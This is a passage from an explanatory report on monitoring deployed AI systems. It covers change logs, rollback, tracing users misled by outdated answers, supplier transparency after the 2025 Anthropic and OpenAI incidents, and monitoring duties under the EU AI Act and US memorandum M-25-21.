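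The owner's most useful tool may be a dated log of every change. Anthropic knew that complaints had increased in August 2025 but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's change in server traffic, because the change was routine. A log should therefore include routine operations and experiments as well as new models, instructions and documents.

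The log should also include events outside the system. The office's software did not change on day 0, so a log of software changes would have no entry to explain the wrong answers. If the log included the new law, the owner could check whether it was the cause as soon as the first complaint about reporting periods came in.

Timing alone is weak evidence in a system that changes often, because almost any rise in complaints will follow some change. Comparing people the change affected with people it didn't helps. Suppose the office edits its instructions on Monday and adds new pages to the library on Wednesday, and complaints rise on Thursday. Of 1,000 conversations that used the new pages, 30 (3%) led to a complaint, compared with 40 (1%) of the 4,000 others. This suggests that the new pages are the cause, if the two groups asked questions of similar difficulty. The stored record of each answer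 makes this comparison possible.

Spacing changes out makes their effects easier to tell apart. After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic announced waiting periods, broader evaluations and gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public, because the internal version had hidden one of the faults.

### Rollback

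Rolling back to an earlier version can protect users before anyone has found the cause of a failure. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm quickly and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic could not reproduce the dropped-token fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents at Microsoft, but engineers corrected code in only 7.6% and rolled something back in 15.2%, because new code takes longer to write and release.

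An organisation can return to an earlier version of an AI system only if it has kept that version. For a system that retrieves documents, the version includes the document library, its search index, the instructions and the settings as well as the model. Some suppliers withdraw old models, so their customers cannot go back to them.

Rollback doesn't help the benefits office, because every earlier version of its library contains the old reporting period. The office needs a way to block one kind of answer. The assistant could refuse questions about reporting periods and refer caseworkers to the legal department until someone has corrected the page. About 2% of questions would then go to people, which the office can manage for a few days. Before the assistant resumes answering these questions, the owner should ask the live system about the reporting period in several wordings to check that it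 no longer retrieves the old page.

### Finding the people already misled

None of the three supplier accounts describes a search for users who had relied on a bad answer, although Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers. Such a search would be difficult for general-purpose products, because the supplier rarely knows what a user did with an answer. It would be easier for an organisation that answers questions about its own rules.

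The benefits office has to start from the day the law changed, not the day of the alarm, and select every answer that used the outdated page. Searching for "30 days" instead would miss answers that said "a month" and return unrelated ones. If the alarm sounds on day 18 and the office stops the answers that day, selecting by page returns about 1,800 answers.

The office needs to start with the claimants who may still be able to report in time, and call or message them the same day. If claimants ask on the day they start work, about 1,000 of these answers are less than ten days old, and most of the claimants who received them can still meet the deadline. The deadline has passed for the other 800, but the office can find out who reported late and correct any penalty without waiting for an appeal. The office also needs to tell caseworkers who received the old answer, since they may repeat it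 from memory after the assistant has stopped giving it.

The search may also show that the failure was larger than the alarm suggested. If the same page gave outdated rules on two other subjects, the system's answers on those subjects need checking too.

### What a customer cannot see

Most organisations rent their model from a supplier and learn of changes only if the supplier announces them. OpenAI did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later acknowledged that its release notes had contained too little information. It has promised to announce such changes in future and to include their known limitations.

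Knowing which model a system uses is not enough to diagnose a failure. In August 2025 the servers and software behind Sonnet 4 had changed, although its customers were still using the same model. The effect also depended on where they bought access. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests reached 16% in the worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect these platforms. A Bedrock customer who read complaints online could have blamed Claude for an unrelated fault in the customer's own system.

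The Claude Code failures did not affect customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API, because the changes were in the product around the model. Asking the supplier for a fixed model version would not have prevented any of the six failures at Anthropic, but it can prevent others, such as those introduced by a new model.

Suppliers lack information too. Rao and colleagues cite research that found developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information they need for monitoring, and that a developer does not know how people use its model unless its customers tell it. A supplier cannot tell, for example, that "30 days" has become wrong in one country's benefits system. Workshop participants also struggled to assess new features before suppliers released the next ones, and some did not know which AI tools their staff used on personal accounts.

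Testing the system daily with questions whose answers are known makes the benefits office less dependent on the supplier's announcements. In its contract, the office can ask for a named contact, prompt notice of faults on the platform it uses, and advance notice of changes to the model, the serving software and default settings. It should also record the date and platform of every answer, so that when the supplier later reports the dates of a fault, the office can identify which answers were given in that period.

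### Legal duties in late 2026

The EU's AI Act sets monitoring duties for high-risk AI systems, which include certain uses in hiring, credit and public benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it into service under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it in its work. An organisation that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own name can be both.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties and dates are now as follows:

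| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions; if it appears to present a risk, inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use; report serious incidents; keep its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
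| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Providers | Report serious incidents to the national authority, investigate them and take corrective action | 2 August 2026 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the later dates, which are fixed and no longer depend on the standards being ready. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* confirms the August 2026 date for Articles 72 and 73.

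Articles 72 and 73 may achieve little before December 2027. They apply only to high-risk systems, and *Article 113* now postpones the rules that define this category. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use.

Providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plan, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

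*Article 73* sets the deadlines for incident reports. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, a serious incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. During its investigation, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. It should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before rolling back.

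These deadlines start when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they do not limit how long it takes to notice it. The threshold for a serious incident is also high: death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A benefit payment that is too low because of an outdated answer would not obviously qualify. The office's fraud score would probably count as high-risk, but an assistant that only explains rules to caseworkers might not.

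In the United States, the main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Rao and colleagues cite its requirement that federal agencies monitor AI continuously. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor their performance and any harmful effects, train and assign people to oversee them, and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply unless they obtain a waiver.

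The memorandum binds federal agencies such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patient safety reports did not mention AI. It does not directly bind private companies or the state and county offices that administer SNAP.
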